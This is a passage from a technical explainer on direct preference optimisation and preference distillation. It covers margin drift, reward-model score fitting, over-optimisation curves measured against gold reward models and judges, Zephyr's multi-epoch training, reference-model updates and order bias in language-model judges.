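The loss also never pushes the two answers back together. Each pair's push is proportional to σ(−m), which falls from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 at a margin of 2 and 0.018 at a margin of 4, but never reaches zero.

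### Where the drift leads

*Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (Fisch, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) analyses what happens when DPO training continues indefinitely. The analysis leaves out prompts and assumes that no answer appears in more than one pair and that the student has a separate adjustable parameter for every answer. Under these assumptions, each margin can grow without affecting the others, and the loss approaches zero only as every margin goes to infinity.

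They prove that a student reaches this minimum whenever the rejected answers' total probability goes to zero and every preferred answer keeps some probability, however small. The rest of the probability can go anywhere, including to answers that aren't in the training data.

Suppose there is one pair, and the reference model gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.4, the rejected answer 0.4 and all other answers 0.2 in total. With β = 0.1, the following two students have the same loss:

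| Model | Preferred answer | Rejected answer | All other answers | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reference model | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.693 |
| Student A | 0.999999 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000001 | 0.018 |
| Student B | 0.000001 | 4 × 10⁻²⁴ | 0.999999 | 0.018 |

Student A almost always gives the preferred answer, and student B almost never does. Student B could still be good if its other answers are good, but the training pair contains no information about them.

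β does not prevent this, although its purpose is to limit drift. A larger β reduces the separation needed for any given loss. Reaching 0.018 takes 40 nats at β = 0.1 but only 4 nats at β = 1. In both cases, the loss continues to fall as the separation grows further. If the data contain a single verdict on a pair, the best fit is a winner that wins every time, which in the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. At any finite β, this requires infinite separation, so β affects how fast the model drifts but does not set a point where the drift stops.

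Conflicting verdicts on a pair would put the minimum of the loss at a finite margin. If 80 out of 100 verdicts favour one answer, the best margin is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39, which is 13.9 nats at β = 0.1. Widening the margin further raises the loss on the 20 opposing verdicts by more than it lowers the loss on the other 80. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that the best reward is finite if every preference probability is strictly between 0 and 1, and *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) proves that DPO then has a single best solution in a broad class of settings. However, most datasets have only one verdict per pair, and a teacher model that always chooses its most likely verdict would give the same one if asked again.

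### How far this applies to real students

Real students do not have a separate parameter for each answer, and developers stop training long before any probability reaches zero. They usually make about one pass over the pairs, according to *3D-Properties* (2024). The recipe in *Smaller Models, Better Rejects* also uses one pass, with a learning rate for DPO that is a tenth of the rate for imitation. In practice, this kind of schedule ends the drift. Fisch and colleagues argue that their result is still relevant because a large student has far more parameters than there are pairs, so it can come close to fitting each pair separately.

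Several experiments have found the early part of this drift. *3D-Properties* reports that preferred answers became more likely at first and then less likely as training continued, while probability moved to answers outside the training data. In *DPO-Shift* (2025), the average log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers fell on held-out pairs. In *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026), training Pythia-410M, a small language model, on human preference data lowered the log-probability of preferred answers by 11.9 nats and that of rejected answers by 26.4. The invented figures of 10 and 30 are therefore realistic.

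Some of this fall in the log-probability of preferred answers is expected and may be harmless. Many developers fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before starting DPO. Averaged over the reference model's own answers, log [π(y)/π_ref(y)] equals −KL(π_ref‖π), which is negative whenever the student π differs from the reference. If the preferred answers are typical of what the reference model writes, their average log-probability therefore has to fall as soon as the student changes. *From r to Q* (2024) gives this explanation and finds little trend in runs that skip the fine-tuning stage.

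Whether a fall does harm depends on which answers gain the lost probability. When training lowers one token's log-probability, it raises each other token's logit in proportion to its own current probability, so the most likely of them gains the most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and finds that it gets stronger as the rejected answer becomes less likely, as it does late in DPO training. In the Pythia experiment, the student's most likely output gained 5.9 nats while the preferred answers lost probability.

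Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that the gain in probability can go to an answer with the opposite meaning. They trained models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model learned to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" became more likely. In other cases the gain went to harmless variants of the preferred word, such as its lower-case form.

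The researchers also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to prefer refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, the reverse of what the training was for. They attribute this to pairs whose two answers look very similar to the model. To find such pairs, they add up the model's internal representations over each answer, giving a vector h₊ for the preferred answer and h₋ for the rejected one, and calculate

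h₊ · h₋ − ‖h₊‖².

Pairs with high values contributed most to the fall in the preferred answers' probability. Removing these pairs largely preserved refusals and worked better than adding an imitation loss on the preferred answers.

A very simple model studied by Fisch and colleagues shows why similar answers cause problems in training. The model ignores word order and has one adjustable score per word. Suppose the preferred sentence is "the cat sat on the mat" and the rejected one is "the cat sat on the rug". Only the last word differs, so training keeps raising the score of "mat" and lowering that of "rug". The most likely six-word output soon becomes "mat mat mat mat mat mat", and the probability of the preferred sentence eventually goes to zero. This happens more slowly for pairs with little in common, so a developer who stops early enough to protect the similar pairs may stop before the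 student has learned enough from the dissimilar ones.

Sharing parameters between preference pairs can help or hurt. Pairs that push the same weights in opposite directions can limit each other's effect, as conflicting verdicts do. However, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that, although one update on a single pair made the preferred answer more likely, updates from many pairs interfered with each other, which may lower the preferred answers' probability. DPO can also fail when the student has too few parameters. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) constructs a case with three answers and one parameter in which DPO reverses a preference and lowers the average reward.

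The margin may not show any of this, so a developer should record the preferred answers' log-probability separately. In *Smaller Models, Better Rejects*, the margins did not predict which source of rejected answers would produce the best student, so a larger margin is not a reliable sign of better training data. It also helps to check how probable the preferred answers are under the student before DPO begins. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) found that DPO on a teacher's mathematical solutions beat plain imitation for most students, but not for those that initially gave the preferred solutions the lowest probability. Those students did better if they imitated the solutions first.

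### Fitting the differences between scores

Fisch and colleagues propose replacing the win-or-lose labels with a reward model's scores. They first train a reward model on the ranked pairs. The student then learns to make its margin equal to the difference between the two scores. For answers y₁ and y₂, the loss is

[ r(y₁) − r(y₂) − m ]²,

where m is the student's margin for y₁ over y₂. This is distillation in the usual sense, with the reward model as the teacher and the student's implicit reward as the output that has to match. The developer can calculate all the scores before training starts, and the reward model can be larger than the student.

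Suppose the reward model scores the preferred answer 1.5 points above the rejected one. The target margin is then 1.5, which is 15 nats of separation at β = 0.1. The student whose preferred and rejected answers lost 10 and 30 nats has a margin of 2. This is above the target, so its loss is 0.25 and training pulls the two answers closer together, whereas DPO would have kept separating them. If the answers have equal scores, the target margin is zero and neither has to be labelled as preferred.

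The target is finite because the reward model gives every answer a finite score. But the reward model usually trains on win-or-lose labels too, so its score differences could also grow towards infinity. Fisch and colleagues argue that a separate reward model is easier to regularise, and they cite earlier work in which such models generalised better than DPO's implicit rewards. In effect, the developer must now decide when to stop training the reward model.

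A finite separation also doesn't determine how likely each answer should be. Changes of −10 and −25 nats in the two answers' log-probabilities fit a target of 15 as well as changes of +5 and −10. Fisch and colleagues prove that their loss leads to the best student under the original KL-limited objective, but only if the training data cover every possible pair of answers. With full coverage, the differences determine every probability, because the probabilities must add up to one. A real dataset covers a tiny fraction of possible pairs, so probability can move to answers that the reward model never scored.

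The pessimistic version addresses this problem and also allows for a reward model that may be wrong. It takes a set of plausible reward models, scores each student by its smallest improvement over the reference model under any of them, and looks for the student with the highest score. A set that is too small may contain no good reward model, but if the set is too varied, almost any change scores badly under at least one of them, so the student stays close to the reference model.

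In practice, the student is trained to fit whichever reward model in the set it already matches best, and the loss includes a penalty, γ · KL(π_ref‖π), with strength γ. This is a forward KL with the reference model in the teacher's place, so it grows when the student stops giving probability to answers the reference model would write. Unlike β in the DPO loss, the penalty continues to restrain the student however large the margin becomes. In Fisch and colleagues' experiments, it slowed the fall in the log-probability of both preferred and rejected answers.

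### Results with biased and unbiased preferences

Fisch and colleagues tested these methods on summarising Reddit posts, giving the student misleading preferences about length. One reward model, the oracle, labelled all the preference pairs and later scored the students' summaries, so its scores counted as the truth. The oracle preferred the longer summary in 61 per cent of pairs with a clear difference in length. The researchers then selected training sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won from 20 to 80 per cent of the time.

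The hardest training sets were those where shorter summaries usually won, because this contradicted the oracle's general preference for longer ones. When the longer summary won at most half the time, every method that fitted score differences beat DPO. The best results generally came from a pessimistic version with five reward models, each trained on a subset with a different length bias. The advantage probably arose because the student often matched reward models whose bias was the opposite of its training set's. When longer summaries won more than 60 per cent of the time, a single reward model without the penalty did best.

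The gains were much smaller on ordinary preference data. On a dataset of helpful conversations, a language-model judge compared each trained student with the model before preference training:

| Method | Win rate | Ties |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 64.2% | 1.0% |
| Score differences, one reward model | 65.6% | 1.0% |
| Score differences, five reward models and penalty | 65.8% | 1.3% |

The version with five reward models won 49.7 per cent of direct comparisons with DPO and lost 46.9 per cent, while the version with one reward model won and lost equally often.

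These experiments are better evidence about biased data than about stopping. The researchers used a validation set to choose a checkpoint from each run, so the results do not show how far each method would have declined if training had continued. In Fisch and colleagues' analysis of a single pair, adding the penalty to ordinary DPO also gives a finite optimum, but in the experiments DPO with the penalty did no better than the methods that fitted score differences. This suggests that the reward models' scores contributed more than the finite target did.

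A finite target is also only as good as the reward model behind it. If the reward model gives an extra point for length alone, a student that fits it perfectly will learn to favour long answers by exactly that amount. Further training would then improve the fit but make the answers worse, as happens in ordinary distillation when a student learns an imperfect teacher's faults late in training. Using several reward models helps only if their faults differ. Nath and colleagues also consider the set of reward models impractical because it needs careful construction. Their own method, which uses a single reward model and no reference model, earned higher average rewards than both DPO and the five-model version, but it depends even more on that reward model being right.

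### Preference-based self-distillation

Yu and colleagues' *Preference-Based Self-Distillation* changes the reference model and generates new pairs throughout training. Each pair consists of an answer from the teacher, which is the starting model with a worked solution in its prompt, and one from the current student. The teacher's answer always counts as the preferred one. The loss has the same form as DPO's, but the margin compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's:

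m = β · { log [π(w)/π_teacher(w)] − log [π(l)/π_teacher(l)] }.

With DPO, every margin begins at zero, but here the student and the reference differ from the start. The teacher's answers are usually more likely under the teacher, and the student's answers under the student, so the average margin starts below zero and the loss starts above 0.69.

Replacing π_ref with π_teacher in the KL-limited objective makes the teacher the new reference. By the same derivation as before, the best student is the teacher with its probabilities shifted towards answers with higher rewards. Yu and colleagues prove that this student is at least as good as the teacher under that objective. But the proof does not guarantee better answers, because the training does not measure the reward and treats the teacher's answer as the better one even if it is wrong.

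The fresh pairs may give the method a stopping point that DPO lacks. If the student matched the teacher exactly, the preferred and rejected answers would come from the same distribution, every margin would be zero, and the updates would cancel on average. DPO on a fixed dataset has no such balance because it keeps lowering the probability of the same rejected answers. A student that isn't given the solution will never match the teacher exactly, so in practice the balance can only be approximate. The balance is also at the point where the student matches the teacher, not where it becomes the better student described in the derivation.

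The experiments compared the preference method with on-policy self-distillation by KL matching. On the 2025 AIME problems, accuracy peaked early and then declined with KL matching, but continued to rise with the preference method. After 500 updates, the 8-billion-parameter student scored 71.0 per cent with the preference method and 70.1 per cent with KL matching, up from 65.3 per cent before training.

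Yu and colleagues trained the preference method for another 500 updates, with these results on the same problems:

| Student's parameters | Update 500 | Lowest, updates 600–1,000 | Highest, updates 600–1,000 | Update 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 billion | 71.0% | 71.1% | 71.8% | 71.6% |
| 4 billion | 68.7% | 68.3% | 69.5% | 69.5% |
| 1.7 billion | 44.4% | 43.8% | 44.6% | 44.3% |

These results support the claim that the method is stable for 1,000 updates on competition mathematics. The researchers did not extend the KL-matching runs, so the evidence that the method is more stable than KL matching comes only from the first 500 updates. After training on mathematics, the 4-billion-parameter student stayed within about one percentage point of its original scores on science, coding and instruction-following tests, but the researchers did not track those scores over the longer run.

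The cause of the stability is less certain. The preference method uses a different loss from KL matching and also trains on answers written by the teacher, and no experiment changed only the reference back to the starting model. The result does not seem to depend on a finely tuned β, since the 4-billion-parameter student's AIME 2025 score stayed between 68.2 and 68.9 per cent as β varied from 0.02 to 0.5. Replacing the fixed teacher with an updated copy every five updates lowered the student's average on three competitions from 64.0 to 63.4 per cent.

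## How judged win rates rise and fall in preference training

DPO's loss can keep falling towards zero for as long as training continues, but that alone does not make a student's answers worse. Researchers have to save checkpoints during training and judge each one's answers to find out when quality drops. The timing varies widely. Win rates often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data in one set of experiments, but a well-known chat model scored best after its third pass.

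### Gold and proxy reward models

The first careful measurements of this kind came before DPO and used reinforcement learning. Measuring a whole curve with human judges would have been expensive, so Gao and colleagues replaced them with a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They called this the gold model and treated its scores as true quality. They used its rankings of answer pairs to train smaller proxy reward models. They then trained a student to score well with a proxy and recorded the student's gold score during training.

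They also tried best-of-n sampling, in which the student generates n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. This leaves the student's weights unchanged, but a larger n optimises the answers more strongly against the proxy, much as longer training does. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as this optimisation increased.

To describe the curves, the researchers measured the student's drift from its starting model by d, the square root of the KL divergence between them. In reinforcement learning without a drift penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of updates, so d is roughly proportional to training time. The gain in gold score, R, closely followed these formulas:

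- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d)
- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(a − bd)

Here a and b are positive constants, fitted separately for each method. Roughly, a reflects how quickly the student improves at first, and b reflects how quickly the proxy's errors offset that improvement.

### Where the curve peaks

The peak of the reinforcement-learning curve is where its slope is zero. The slope is a − b log d − b, which is zero when log d = a/b − 1, so the peak is at

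d* = exp(a/b − 1).

Substituting this into the formula gives a maximum gain of b · d*. The gain falls to zero when log d = a/b, which is e (about 2.7) times as far from the starting model as the peak. The table shows an invented example with a = 1 and b = 0.5.

| d | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.31 |
| 2.72 (peak) | 7.4 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 16 | 1.23 |
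| 6 | 36 | 0.62 |
| 7.39 | 54.6 | 0 |

The curve is fairly flat near the top, so a developer does not have to find the exact peak. Stopping anywhere between a KL divergence of 4 and 16 keeps at least 90 per cent of the maximum gain. But the position of the peak depends heavily on the proxy. If a better proxy lowered b from 0.5 to 0.4, the peak would move from a KL divergence of 7.4 to about 20, and the maximum gain would rise from 1.36 to 1.79.

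Larger proxies did have this effect in the experiments, lowering *b* while leaving *a* almost constant. More preference data also helped. Training a proxy for one epoch on four times as many comparisons raised the gold score considerably, but training it for four epochs on the same comparisons left the score unchanged. A 6-billion-parameter student gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

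Gao and colleagues show that if a proxy's score were the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed, then part of the gain in that score under optimisation would be noise, but true quality would never fall. Because the gold score did fall, the proxies' errors must have been more harmful than such noise. They may, for example, have been larger among the unusual answers that optimisation favours.

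The researchers found the formulas by trial and error. The reinforcement learning formula is unreliable near the start, where its slope is infinite. The researchers tested the best-of-n formula more strictly, choosing it using results for n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicting the curve up to n = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning drifted much further than best-of-n sampling for the same improvement, so a KL divergence that is safe for one method may not be safe for another. Penalising drift made the student stop drifting sooner, as early stopping would, but did not improve the gold score at any given KL divergence. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

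### How far the preference data can take a student

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, they prove that the average gain cannot exceed

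σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The second term in the minimum arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Even a student that knew exactly how good each of these was could only pick the best one available, and the best of N normal draws improves very slowly as N grows.

If p is 0.01, 30,000 comparisons can support a KL divergence of about 6.4, and 300,000 can support about 8.7. Ten times as much data therefore raises the maximum possible gain by only about 17 per cent. Drift beyond these values cannot raise the maximum and may make the answers worse.

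In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, a formula of this form explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in gains. Under the paper's assumptions, the upper limit holds regardless of how the developer uses the comparisons, so it would also apply to DPO. But the experiments tested only best-of-n sampling and a method that reweights the starting model's answers according to the proxy's scores.

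### The same curve without a reward model

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, so it was unclear whether it would show the same rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three use the margin m between the preferred and rejected answers, but their losses treat it differently:

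| Method | Loss for one pair | When the loss stops widening the margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−m)) | never |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | at m = 1, and it narrows wider margins |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − m) | at m = 1 |

The students were Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They first learned to summarise Reddit posts by imitation, then trained for one epoch on 92,000 pairs of summaries. The researchers repeated this with seven values of β, the setting that controls how strongly the loss discourages drift. GPT-4 then compared each student's summaries of 256 held-out posts with summaries from the dataset, in random order.

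For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as drift increased, both across the final students from runs with different values of β and within a single run. In runs that allowed more drift, the win rate usually peaked after a quarter of the epoch (about 23,000 pairs, or 180 updates) and then fell, while KL divergence kept rising. DPO training had not yet repeated any pair, so memorising repeated pairs cannot explain the decline.

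With 256 posts, the standard error on each win rate is about 3 points, and the researchers tested only a few checkpoints per run, so the exact position of each peak is uncertain. But the same pattern appeared in so many runs that it is unlikely to be chance. The researchers also found similar curves for DPO and SLiC with a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on conversations.

Students trained with IPO drifted and declined less than those trained with the other two methods, and the largest hardly declined at all. This supports the idea that a finite target helps. But SLiC also has a finite target, and its students did about as well as DPO's. One possible reason is that the target can require a very large separation. At β = 0.01, a margin of 1 requires 100 nats, and a student may start to get worse long before it reaches that.

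The formula from Gao and colleagues fits these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the form used for best-of-n sampling, fits about equally well, so the results support a peak but do not favour either of these two formulas. The choice between them affects the predicted rate of decline after the peak, because the gain disappears at twice the peak distance under the quadratic in d and at 2.7 times under the formula from Gao and colleagues.

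People chose the preferred summaries in this dataset, so the experiments test the loss but not a teacher model's labels. A teacher might label more consistently than a group of people, which could delay the peak in win rate. It might instead repeat the same mistake in thousands of pairs, which could make the peak come earlier.

### Model size and answer length

The student's size mattered much more here than in the reinforcement-learning experiments. The 1-billion-parameter student drifted furthest, had the lowest win rates and began to over-optimise almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter student was the most resistant. A likely reason is that a DPO student also serves as its own reward model, and larger reward models had already proved harder to over-optimise. Most developers want a small student from distillation, and its win rate may therefore peak earlier.

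Longer answers could explain the decline in win rate, because students trained with DPO often write longer answers as training continues. Rafailov and colleagues tested this by adding a length correction to the loss for the 2.8-billion-parameter student. Its win rate still rose and fell, and the decline may have been worse. With little drift, it also won less often than the student without the correction. The student can evidently over-optimise in other ways when length is controlled.

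The researchers also measured how well an answer's length predicted its implicit reward. Length predicted reward better for the smallest student than for the two larger ones, and better for students that had drifted less than for those that had drifted more. The researchers suggest that a student with limited capacity, or little room to change, relies more on simple features such as length. This might explain why the smallest student did so badly, but they did not test the connection directly.

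### Loss and accuracy do not predict the win rate

Developers training with DPO usually watch the loss and the preference accuracy, which is the share of pairs for which the student's implicit reward is higher for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues compared both measures with win rates across their checkpoints.

With DPO and SLiC, accuracy had little or no relationship to the win rate. With IPO, students with higher accuracy won slightly more often, but only because larger students had both higher accuracy and higher win rates. Among IPO students of the same size, accuracy and win rate were unrelated. The loss predicted the win rate no better than accuracy did.

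The win rate can fall without loss or accuracy getting worse, partly because loss and accuracy depend on how the student scores two existing answers, while the win rate depends on what it writes. In the degenerate solutions to DPO, a student can rank every pair correctly and still almost never write anything like the preferred answers. Accuracy also counts a pair as correct whether the margin is 0.1 or 10, so it can stay the same while the student continues to drift.

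As the probability of the preferred answers fell on held-out pairs, the win rate first rose and then dropped, so a fall in this probability is not a reliable warning sign either. A developer who stopped training when it first fell would have missed most of the improvement.

### Three epochs of preference distillation

Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter chat model, is the main counterexample to early stopping. It is also a clear case of preference distillation, because a teacher model, GPT-4, supplied all the preference labels. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, first trained the base model Mistral 7B to imitate about 200,000 conversations generated by GPT-3.5. They then trained it with DPO on 64,000 prompts, each with answers from four models that GPT-4 had scored. They used the highest-scoring answer as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other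 three.

After one epoch of DPO, the student ranked essentially all the training pairs correctly. In most machine learning this would be a sign of serious overfitting and a reason to stop. But the scores on two conversation tests, both with GPT-4 as the judge, continued to improve:

| Training | MT-Bench (out of 10) | AlpacaEval win rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Imitation only | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| One epoch of DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |
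| Three epochs of DPO (released model) | 7.34 | 90.6% |

Nearly all the improvement on AlpacaEval came after the student reached perfect training accuracy. The standard error on each AlpacaEval figure is a little over one point, so the rise from 86.1 to 90.6 per cent is probably real.

After one epoch of imitation, the best student came from three epochs of DPO. After longer imitation, extra DPO training lowered the scores. The best length for preference training can therefore depend on the imitation stage before it, and a developer who changes that stage should look for the peak again.

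A stronger starting model and more varied prompts may have helped Zephyr sustain its judged quality for longer than the Pythia students. Gentler training alone does not explain the difference, because Zephyr had the same peak learning rate and its three epochs came to about 6,000 updates, more than 30 times the 180 after which many of the Pythia students peaked.

Its scores could also be misleading, because GPT-4 both labelled the training pairs and judged the results. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4 tends to favour models distilled from it and wordy answers that may be wrong. In the later epochs, the student may have learned to match these biases as well as to give better answers. Its scores might also have fallen if training had continued past three epochs.

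### Overfitting as a warning sign

The Pythia students declined during their first pass over the preference pairs, so it is not safe to continue training just because no pair has been repeated. Zephyr was still improving long after it had fitted its pairs perfectly, so perfect training accuracy alone is not enough reason to stop. Overfitting can still do harm, particularly when many labels are wrong.

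Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) show this over a longer run in *LatentCP-DPO*. They trained a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters on human preferences from the HelpSteer2 dataset. They reversed 20 per cent of the training labels at random, left the test labels unchanged and trained for up to 16 epochs, repeating each run with eight random seeds. The table shows the results for ordinary DPO after four and eight epochs.

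| Measure | Epoch 4 | Epoch 8 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loss on training pairs | 0.328 | 0.114 |
| Loss on test pairs | 0.682 | 0.734 |
| Accuracy on test pairs | 57.1% | 54.1% |

The training loss fell by almost two thirds while the test loss rose, which is ordinary overfitting. A student that gave both answers in every pair an equal chance would have a test loss of 0.693. By epoch 8, ordinary DPO had become so confident in its mistakes that its test loss exceeded 0.693, although it still picked the right answer more than half the time.

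The paper's own method limits this confidence. It uses a separate set of labelled pairs to estimate which verdicts are plausible for each new pair. If only one verdict is plausible, the loss widens the margin in its favour only until its probability reaches a chosen limit, 0.8 in this experiment. If both are plausible, the loss pushes the margin towards zero. Between epochs 4 and 8, the test loss with this method stayed at 0.679 and accuracy near 57.4 per cent. The 0.8 limit happened to match the share of labels the researchers had left unchanged, which may have favoured the method.

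These figures measure how well the student predicts preferences between existing answers, not how good its own answers are. In another experiment, the researchers used a reward model to judge answers written by a larger student, and the new method scored slightly higher than DPO. But they tested only the final checkpoints, so the results do not show whether overfitting to preferences makes answers worse over time. It might not, since Kopiczko and colleagues' reasoning models improved while their held-out loss rose. The random errors also differ from those of a real teacher, whose mistakes are likely to follow a pattern that the student can learn and apply to new prompts.

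### Updating the reference model

Most remedies for over-optimisation try to keep the student close to its reference model. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment*, instead let the reference model follow the student. They tried two kinds of update:

- A soft update moves the reference model's weights part of the way towards the student's after every training step. The new weights are α times the student's plus (1 − α) times the old reference model's.
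- A hard update copies the student into the reference model once every τ steps.

A hard update makes the student and reference model identical again, so every margin returns to zero and every pair regains its original influence. The researchers tried this because, once margins are large, each pair has little effect on the student and the loss surface is nearly flat. They suggest that if training has already made both answers less likely, the drop is then hard to reverse. A hard update also removes the fixed anchor, which lets the student drift further. It returns the loss to 0.69, so a developer who uses this method can no longer compare losses across a whole run.

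In a small artificial problem with known probabilities, ordinary DPO moved probability to sequences outside the training data, and updating the reference model reduced this shift. Results on language models were also mostly positive. The table gives win rates for two 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for answer length, and on Arena-Hard. GPT-4 judged the answers on both benchmarks.

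| Method | Base model, AlpacaEval 2 | Base model, Arena-Hard | Instruct model, AlpacaEval 2 | Instruct model, Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 18.2% | 15.9% | 40.3% | 32.6% |
| DPO, soft updates | 27.3% | 21.3% | 43.5% | 34.7% |
| DPO, hard updates | 27.7% | 20.2% | 42.8% | 32.4% |

The base model, which like Zephyr trained on pairs that GPT-4 had ranked, gained the most. The instruct model, which had already had extensive training as an assistant, gained little after the adjustment for length. Hard updates raised its unadjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 37.9 to 47.2 per cent, so much of that increase may reflect longer answers. The researchers took the scores for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper that used the same set-up, so small differences between the runs could have affected the comparison.

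Direct comparisons using Pythia models gave mixed results. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested students of three sizes on summaries and conversations, with one soft and one hard setting for updating the reference model in each case. Updating won more often than it lost against ordinary DPO in 8 of the 12 comparisons. For the student with 12 billion parameters, both kinds of update lost slightly on summaries.

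Frequent updates could sharply lower the win rate. On summaries, the 2.8-billion-parameter student beat ordinary DPO by 47.4 to 42.0 per cent with a hard update every 512 steps, but lost by 30.4 to 59.6 per cent with one every 64 steps. The successful Llama runs updated every 32 steps, so the intervals that work well can differ between models.

To find out whether the method reduces over-optimisation or only speeds up training, Gorbatovski and colleagues varied β and plotted GPT-4's ratings of 150 answers against KL divergence. Ordinary DPO and the new versions scored about the same at low divergence, but as divergence grew, ordinary DPO began to decline while the new versions kept improving to a higher peak. Updating the reference model therefore seems to postpone the peak, but a developer would still need to look for it.

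A later comparison is less favourable. In *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on conversations. They found that both kinds of update caused more drift than ordinary DPO. At the same KL divergence, both also did worse than the paper's own method, ε-DPO, which keeps the reference model fixed and adjusts β for each pair.

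To choose β, ε-DPO estimates how the student would behave if it had trained with a slightly lower or higher value, by moving its logits slightly away from the reference model's or slightly towards them, respectively. If either change in β would separate the preferred answer from the rejected one more clearly, the method makes that change for that pair. Otherwise β stays the same. DPO already calculates both sets of logits, so this adds little computation.

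With the Llama 3 instruct model, ε-DPO reached a length-adjusted win rate of 46.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2 and 36.7 per cent on Arena-Hard, both higher than any other method in the table. Its unadjusted AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 44.9 per cent, below the 47.2 per cent for hard updates. Lee, Han and colleagues copied the competing scores from earlier papers. Their Gemma experiment is the fairer test of how much drift each method needs, because it trained all the methods under the same conditions.

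## When the judge itself misleads

GPT-4 supplied most of the win rates in the DPO experiments, and another judge might have produced different curves. A judge's errors matter little if they affect every checkpoint equally, but they are misleading when they depend on something that training changes, such as the length of the answers or their similarity to the teacher's.

### How a judge produces a verdict

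A language-model judge is an ordinary language model whose prompt contains a question, two answers labelled A and B, and instructions for comparing them. It replies in text, which software converts into a score. In the original version of AlpacaEval 2, the judge writes a single token naming the better answer, and the software uses that token's probability to compute the score. Arena-Hard's judge first writes its own answer to the question, then chooses one of five verdicts.

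Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeArena*, combine several such benchmarks in one open-source program. By default, the judge gives each answer a score from 0 to 10, and the program calculates the probability that B wins as

1 / (1 + e^(−0.3(s_B − s_A))),

where s_A and s_B are the two scores. Equal scores give 0.5. If B scores 9, its probability of winning is 0.57 when A scores 8 and 0.82 when A scores 4, so a narrow win counts for less than a clear one.

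The win rate also depends on how ties and missing verdicts are counted. In a sample run of 30 comparisons, a model had 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties and 2 missing verdicts. Its win rate of 14.3 per cent is (3 + 1)/28, which counts each tie as half a win and leaves out the missing verdicts. Leaving out missing verdicts could hide a decline if a student starts writing endless answers that the judge can't process.

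The program can also ask the judge for an explanation before the scores, or run every comparison in both orders. Lushtaku and colleagues used neither option when they compared eight open models, probably because both cost more. A developer can choose either setting but should keep the settings, judge and prompt wording the same for every checkpoint.

### Answer order

A judge that picks the same position before and after two answers are swapped must be wrong once, because the order does not change which answer is better. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges on summaries of 200 newspaper articles about science. When the judges had to choose a winner, they picked the same position in both orders for 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

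Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested a different panel of four judges in *Who Judges Matters* and found that 55.4 per cent of verdicts changed when the answers swapped places, rising to 78.8 per cent for Gemma 2. Random inconsistency cannot explain rates this high. If a judge picks a particular answer with probability p in either order, its two verdicts disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most one half.

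The same judge can favour different positions in different studies. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer most of the time on 21 of 29 questions, but in *BayesJudge* (2026) it chose the second in 83 per cent of the comparisons where order affected its choice. Prompt layout may be one reason. Zarei and colleagues' judges usually favoured whichever summary was next to the article, so moving the article from the end of the prompt to the beginning often reversed the bias.

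Order bias can hide part of a real decline. Suppose order alone decides half of a judge's comparisons, and the student wins 74 per cent of the others at checkpoint 3 and 56 per cent at checkpoint 5. If the developer runs each comparison in both orders, the student wins half of those that order decides. The reported win rates are then 62 and 53 per cent, as in the invented run from the first section, so an 18-point decline looks like a 9-point one.

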